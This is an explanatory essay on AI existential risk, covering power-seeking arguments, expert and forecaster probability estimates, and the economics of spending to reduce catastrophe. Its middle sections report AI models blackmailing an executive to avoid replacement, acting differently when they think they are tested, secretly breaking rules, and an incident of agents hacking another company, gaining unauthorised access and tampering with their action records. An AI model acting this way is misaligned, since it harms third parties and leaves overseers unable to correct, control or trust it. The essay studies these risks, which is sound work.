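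The disagreement over whether a machine would try to seize power depends on how much it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it cares about harming people. Suppose a machine gets 90 points by cooperating with people, 100 by successfully seizing power, and nothing if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it also subtracts 20 points for the harm an attempt would do to people, trying is never worthwhile, even if success is certain. But if seizing power would bring 1,000 points, trying is worthwhile at any chance above 11%, even with the same 20 points subtracted.

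A little concern for people would be enough to restrain a machine with modest aims, but perhaps not one whose goal can absorb unlimited resources. The machine's chance of success also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once imagined a machine turning the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a plan that would make sense only if the machine had a real chance of taking over the planet.

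### Whether people could stop it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that catastrophe is the default outcome. In their account, developers grow AI systems through training without understanding what they have made, and the systems end up with preferences that merely happened to work during training. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet food because it contained energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect that a superintelligence with such stray preferences would rather use the Earth's matter and energy for other things than keep people alive. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

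Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system that caused damage by taking instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. People also don't have to rely on perfect goals, since they can limit a machine's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off.

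Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that training gives developers poor control over a machine's goals and still expect a very different outcome. The two pairs disagree about whether a very intelligent system can get power that nobody has given it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would mostly have to wait for institutions to adopt it, which would give people time to find faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to bypass institutions, for instance by breaking into computers, manipulating people or inventing new technology.

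The electricity comparison is much more convincing for hospitals than for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. As AI takes over that research, people may lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. Chan and his co-authors add in the GovAI paper that a system with bad goals could secretly corrupt the training of its successors. All of this could happen before the rest of the economy adopts AI.

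The argument about small jobs also assumes that the next system won't be too different from the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that self-improvement could produce larger jumps between releases, so that society couldn't learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong if progress stays gradual, but would be much weaker in an intelligence explosion. Even then, the machine would still need some way to turn its intelligence into physical power.

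### Tests and real incidents

Researchers have tested AI systems in situations where misbehaving would serve the systems' goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one test, emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

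That is alarming, but the researchers had designed the situation so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. The model may also have treated the story as fiction and done what the plot suggested, though one result counts against this explanation. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves outside one.

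OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research ran into the same problem in September 2025. They trained a model called o3 to stop secretly breaking rules, and its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement.

The most serious public incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. According to the GovAI paper, the agents coordinated with one another, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

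The agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence quite well on a small scale. While pursuing a trivial goal, they acquired access, cooperated and interfered with the evidence. They hacked another company even though they could presumably have explained why that is wrong, so GPT-4o's good answer about cancer is only limited reassurance.

The incident does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, had any goal that outlasted the test, or wished to harm people. OpenAI had also given them hacking tasks, so it is unclear whether agents with ordinary office tasks would behave similarly. Thorstad's main point still holds, because breaking rules to do well in a test is very far from permanently disempowering humanity.

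The attack is also mixed evidence about whether people can correct such systems in time. The agents obtained access that no institution had granted them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People were still able to contain the agents. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked that pause to a September incident in which an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. A week's delay did not lead to catastrophe with these systems, but it might with much more capable ones.

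### Catastrophes that need no hostile machine

An AI system that always did what its users wanted could still contribute to a catastrophe. The GovAI paper describes three kinds of risk from an intelligence explosion: people could lose control of AI, AI could advance faster than society can adapt, and it could destroy the checks on people who hold power. Only loss of control requires a machine to act against people's wishes.

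Faster progress would not help attackers and defenders equally. AI might design a virus and a vaccine at the same speed, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into one person after another. Chan and his co-authors think defenders have a better chance in computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of software.

Automation could also remove a limit on rulers' power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If machines did their jobs, a small group could seize a country without much support and might be very hard to remove afterwards. Making AI more obedient would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A takeover that permanently prevented everyone else from shaping the future could count as an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill many people.

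An intelligence explosion could also lead to war between countries. It might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one. A government that expects a rival to gain such a lead has a reason to attack before it becomes helpless, even if war would be terrible for both sides.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise the view that everything depends on whether AI systems have the right goals. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think at normal speed, so it is as if everyone had lived through the real century awake for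 only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Trustworthy AI advisers would help with some of these problems. But other problems might arrive before such advisers exist, and some solutions only work in advance. For example, rivals might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

There are reasons to expect something less dramatic. Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in general, that new technologies still need experiments and supply chains, and that rivals may quickly copy one another's advances. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also applies, since an army can't fight with weapons that exist only as designs. These delays would do less to prevent a war started out of fear, because a government might attack as soon as it believed, even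 wrongly, that a rival was about to get a decisive lead.

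## How likely the catastrophe is, and how far such numbers can be trusted

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any estimate of the probability of one must rest on judgements about the future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making such estimates. Published figures range from well under 1% to more than 90%.

Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. In the same post he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, so someone quoting his "probability of doom" could use either number.

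### Multiplying the steps to disaster

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. The AI systems it considers outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to recognize what they would gain from power.

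| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
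| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first gave these figures in 2021, and a year later he said his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Moderate changes to the probabilities can double the result. For example, raising the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% gives about 12%.

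Nothing in the table requires an intelligence explosion, which Carlsmith says he focuses on less than some other writers do. The table leaves out the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power or start a war, so it isn't an estimate of all the risk from AI.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

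- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The table gives the results for five imaginary people.

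| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the pessimist thinks each story is only nine times as likely to fail. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. For example, someone who thinks extremely powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving can put the risk as low as 5% only if they are 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work.

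Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years, which makes survival harder. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 86% over 2,000 years. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade, the total stays below 2%. They expect the danger to keep returning, because whenever systems are safe, developers will be tempted to make them more powerful. That may be right, but much of the pessimism about oversight depends on this forecast about institutions thousands of years from now.

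Both this method and Carlsmith's multiply the chances of everything that has to happen before a catastrophe. Carlsmith's tends to give lower answers because it asks people to doubt the steps to disaster rather than the ways of surviving. Suppose a cautious person gives every speculative claim a 30% chance. With six steps to disaster, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. With four survival stories, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is more than 300 times higher.

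Cappelen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it puts the burden of proof on people who expect things to go well. But a critic can use the same method to lower the estimate by adding more stories. A fifth story, given a 30% probability, would cut it from 24% to 17%.

A better use of the second method is to check the first. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 implies a 60% chance that people would contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Both figures express the same estimate, so anyone who finds 40% reasonable but 60% much too hopeful has not yet settled on a number.

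### Whether long chains mislead

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone can make an idea look unlikely by splitting it into many steps, giving each a modest-sounding probability and multiplying the probabilities together. Nate Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's report in 2021 and reached a far higher estimate using Carlsmith's own premises.

One problem is that people avoid numbers close to 100%. If each of six steps is really 90% likely, the chance that all six happen is 53%. A cautious person who writes 75% for each step gets 18%.

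People also forget to update the probability of later steps when earlier ones happen. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each of the six steps is 90% likely, or easy to control, in which case each is 30% likely. Taken alone, each step is 60% likely, and multiplying the six together gives 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The correct probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. If the first few steps have happened, AI is probably hard to control, and the remaining steps are much more likely than they looked at the start.

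A single chain of multiplied probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that using one multiplication for every mechanism would hide important differences between them. It therefore adds the risk from routes that involve a sudden, civilisation-scale catastrophe to the risk from routes that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

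None of this shows that the true number is high. Plans with many uncertain steps usually fail, and adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even though each detail makes it less likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, so he did not make the mistake in the 60% example, although it's hard for anyone to be sure they have imagined the earlier steps vividly enough. A sensible precaution is to merge the six premises into two or three and estimate again. If the answer changes a lot, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

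### What experts and forecasters say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5% in each of three surveys, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in late 2023. The 2023 respondents were about 15% of the people contacted.

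In 2023 AI Impacts also put other versions of the question to different groups of respondents.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 19% |

The third outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably made the third outcome easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. These surveys show that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but the estimates aren't reliable to within a factor of two.

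AI researchers are not necessarily experts on this question either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or people who are already worried could seek them out.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams. They earned money for good forecasts and persuasive explanations. The median forecasts for events before 2100 were as follows.

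| Event before 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In a follow-up run by the institute, small groups of worried participants and sceptics spent weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Each group understood the other fairly well, but they started from different views about how much the world usually changes and which side has the burden of proof.

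A superforecaster's record is a good reason to listen, but it comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, about kinds of events that have happened before. The superforecasters did badly on AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected, so these results don't show which group to trust about 2100.

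People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was about 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Specialists' answers probably depend less on how the question is asked, but an answer of "1%" may sometimes mean only "very unlikely".

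The best-known individual estimates are a less reliable sample, since striking numbers get quoted. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10–25% while continuing to build AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Geoffrey Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, while Gary Marcus saw no credible near-term scenario for extinction.

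### The forecasts of November 2026

Several prominent forecasts changed sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. Most of the new numbers were about when powerful AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a disaster.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved them much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.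 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's report was their biggest reason. They read it as showing that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Forecasters should change their minds when something that unlikely happens. But the surprise also suggests that the model was wrong in some way they could not firmly identify.

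An earlier arrival date raises the risk in the next few years more than it raises the total. Suppose powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If the chance of it arriving in 2027 rises from 20% to 60%, the risk from a 2027 arrival rises from 2% to 6%, but the risk for the century stays at 9%. The risk for the century rises only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, which seems plausible because people would have had less time to prepare.

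In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He had by then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover needs superintelligence, these last two figures imply that he thinks superintelligence arriving that soon would have well over a 30% chance of taking over.

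*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces and reposts lectures in which Christiano called the risk of takeover within three years high. He compared it to a coin flip if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He also said that there was no quantitative model to turn to and that any number was somebody's subjective opinion.

These two forecasts share some evidence, so they should not count as independent warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also cited METR's finding, along with the autumn's mathematical results. Much of the alarm therefore comes from one heavily redacted report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are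 more likely a few years away than a few months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than benchmark-based forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts had projected. This is a good reason to doubt the 2027 dates, but it has less bearing on the odds of catastrophe this century.

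### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every estimate so far depends on some argument, and the argument could be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability people actually want is

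P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

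One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, despite having strong reasons to be careful. An argument can also rest on a mistaken theory or model, even if every calculation is correct.

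AI forecasts rest on much weaker theory than drug doses do, so the strong optimist's 0.01% estimate is very hard to defend. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times the original estimate.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose that, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would be 95% likely to end in catastrophe. A reader might give their theory of how machines acquire goals an 80% chance of being adequate, and their picture of what a superintelligence could do a 70% chance given that theory. The argument is then 56% likely to be sound. If the risk would otherwise be 5%, the total is

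0.95 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

A 55% chance of catastrophe is still alarming, but the chance of survival has risen from 5% to 45%. Doubt can multiply a tiny estimate by a thousand, but it can cut this one by less than half. People who use the formula to dismiss reassuring arguments should also apply it to alarming ones. It will have little effect in either direction on a moderate estimate like Carlsmith's.

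Correcting an estimate for the chance of being wrong only makes sense if the estimate comes from a single argument. A forecaster who says 3% after considering everything, including that chance, has already made the correction, and repeating it would count the same doubt twice.

### A defensible range

A range of roughly 1% to 30% seems defensible for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI this century. Both ends are judgements, but there are reasons for placing them roughly there.

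Someone has to be very sure that the worried experts are wrong to put the risk below 1%. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up put it at 20% and 0.12%. A person who gives the sceptics' estimate 80% weight and the worried group's 20% ends up at about 4%. Even 95% confidence in the sceptics leaves the risk at about 1%. The case for machine intelligence beyond the human level has become much stronger since 2022, and the sceptics' record on AI progress doesn't justify more than 95% confidence in them.

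An estimate far above 30% requires several uncertain things to all be likely. For example, a 90% chance of superintelligence this century, a 60% chance that it has dangerous goals and a 60% chance that people then fail to stop it multiply to about 32%. The evidence on the last two is thin, since nobody has shown that AI agents hold lasting goals or could defeat a determined effort to shut them down. Someone could still reasonably give a higher estimate, for example because they expect a sudden intelligence explosion, but they would be relying mostly on theory.

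The risk over the next year must be lower than the risk over the century. Christiano's estimate, which is closer to 10% than 1%, is hard for outsiders to check, and it depends on a very fast acceleration that Naam's data are evidence against.

The probabilities in this range are small only in the sense that catastrophe is less likely than not. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or one in ten million over a century. The bottom of the range for AI is 100,000 times that. Philosophers who worry about tiny probabilities of enormous losses usually have in mind numbers closer to the asteroid estimate, or far smaller. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise describes the probabilities people claim in the AI debate as "very far from tiny".

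## Weighing a small probability of an enormous loss

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its size multiplied by its probability. If there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 340 million Americans, the expected loss is 340,000 deaths. This estimate is cautious because it uses a tenth of the lowest probability that seemed defensible for this century and leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born.

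Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use figures of about this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, 340,000 expected deaths come to $3.4 trillion.

A programme that cut the risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, would therefore be worth $340 billion. It would be worth funding at $10 billion but not at $1 trillion. So even a perfect estimate of the risk can't settle how much to spend. That also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which for AI is even harder to estimate.

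### Three attempts at a budget

Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, did this kind of arithmetic in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews the four risks Posner examined, which did not include AI: asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Reason magazine reported a talk in which Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life and $300 trillion for suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. At that cost, the research is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by just two in a million.

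But he put the cost of human extinction at only $600 trillion, which is less than $100,000 for each person living in 2004. By that estimate, extinction would cost less than a plague that left over six billion people alive. Using $7 million per person would have raised the figure more than seventyfold. A hostile review in Mises Daily treated the estimate as accidental proof that the whole method is absurd, but the problem is limited to the low value per life.

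Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, with up to $10 billion going to AI safety and governance. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, which is still well above the programme's cost.

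Most of their assumptions are deliberately cautious, and under ones they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is harder to check. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have better evidence for pandemics. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. AI has no such record, but its share of the budget is small. Given the value they put on avoiding a global catastrophe, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of one by about one in 65,000.

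Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches far larger sums. He starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. A 1% risk of death, at $10 million a life, is worth $100,000 per person to avoid, which is more than a year's GDP per person. His model then asks how much of that risk money can remove:

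risk after spending x = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Society should spend until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of ordinary consumption.

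| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2% and the other assumptions over a wide range. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

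Optimal spending of zero on a 0.1% risk seems to contradict the opening calculation, in which cutting the same risk by a tenth was worth $340 billion. The cost of reducing the risk explains the difference. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Under the same assumptions, the 0.1-point cut that Shulman and Thornley expect for under $400 billion would cost about $9 trillion. In Jones's formula, the first dollar is also only slightly more effective than later ones, whereas a neglected problem probably has some cheap early opportunities. So the model is a poor guide to whether anyone should pay the first hundred researchers, but better evidence that a small risk doesn't justify unlimited spending. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

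A government also can't just add up the best budget for each danger. A research summary from the American Economic Association explains that removing one catastrophe changes how much people would pay to remove the next, so a project to deflect asteroids can lose value when climate change stops being a threat. Governments should compare whole sets of projects, which is much more work.

### When the expected loss has no limit

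These budgets treat a catastrophe as one loss with one probability. A real danger could cause losses of many sizes, and the rarest can matter most. Suppose that each time people's income halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them, and that each further halving is half as likely as the last. Each halving then adds twice as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

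Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that sums like this arise naturally when people don't know how widely outcomes can vary. If they knew that outcomes followed a bell curve with a certain spread, extreme losses would be rare enough to keep the total finite. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than it looks. Accounting for that uncertainty gives a distribution with fat tails, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. Weitzman's dismal theorem is that, however much data people have, there is then no upper limit on what they should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future, unless something limits how bad the future can get.

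Weitzman put in such a limit himself. He wrote λ for the value of civilisation per person, in years of consumption, and derived from it the lowest level to which consumption could fall. On his assumptions about people's aversion to risk, that floor is

D = 1/(1 + λ),

where present consumption is 1. If λ is 100, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and an extra dollar there is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is now. If λ is 1,000, an extra dollar at the floor is worth about a million times as much. The policy can therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

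The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tails are fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach ruin. Anyone who accepts both conditions should pay almost everything they have to reduce even the most remote chance of ruin, whether from the climate or an asteroid, and people don't live that way. This is a strong objection to taking the infinity literally. Weitzman agreed that any reasonable limit makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends on the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

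He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possibly comparable disasters, although his intuition was that climate change was more serious. For AI, the infinity need not arise if only living people count, because AI can't kill more than about 8 billion of them. His more useful lesson is that people shouldn't round a probability down to zero just because they can't measure it well. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) makes a similar argument about human extinction. Unknown probabilities make expected values harder to use, it argues, but economists would lose a disciplined way to think about the loss if they gave up on cost-benefit analysis.

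### Counting people who don't exist yet

The limit of 8 billion disappears if future people count. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If a good charity can save a life for about $5,000, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people with near certainty. If the same money could buy that tiny cut in risk, the cut would look 500 times as good. Bostrom's figures for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers are larger by dozens of orders of magnitude, and on those figures almost nothing else could match the expected value of even a tiny cut in risk.

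All of this assumes that humanity will survive long enough to have those descendants. Thorstad showed in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) how much depends on that. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is then

(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only 4 more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises that to 5. If the risk is 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the later risks remain. But a project that removes only one percentage point of this century's risk gains a whole century if the risk is 1% and a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. People who think the risk will always be high should therefore value a given percentage-point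 reduction in this century's risk less.

The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and the danger will pass. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. AI risk could follow this pattern, for instance if people only have to get through the arrival of superintelligence once. But each new generation of systems could also bring a new risk, as Cappelen and colleagues expect. Thorstad thinks people who claim the danger will pass need much better evidence.

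His argument does not necessarily remove the enormous numbers, however. Someone who gives the hopeful version only a 1% chance still has to multiply 2,000 centuries by 1%, which gives 20 centuries. With Bostrom's larger figures, a one in a trillion chance would be enough. The conclusion then no longer depends on any evidence about AI, which should make people suspicious of the method.

### Pascal's mugging and the devil's tickets

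Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if the wallet is worth $100 and there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, Pascal should hand it over for any promise worth more than $10¹⁷. If Pascal thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can promise a large enough reward to make up for it.

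*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every rule has some unwelcome result, so replacing expected value with another rule would not avoid the difficulty. In the paper's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and continues with further offers of the same kind. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

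There are only three ways to avoid calling the last ticket better than the first, or to live with it:

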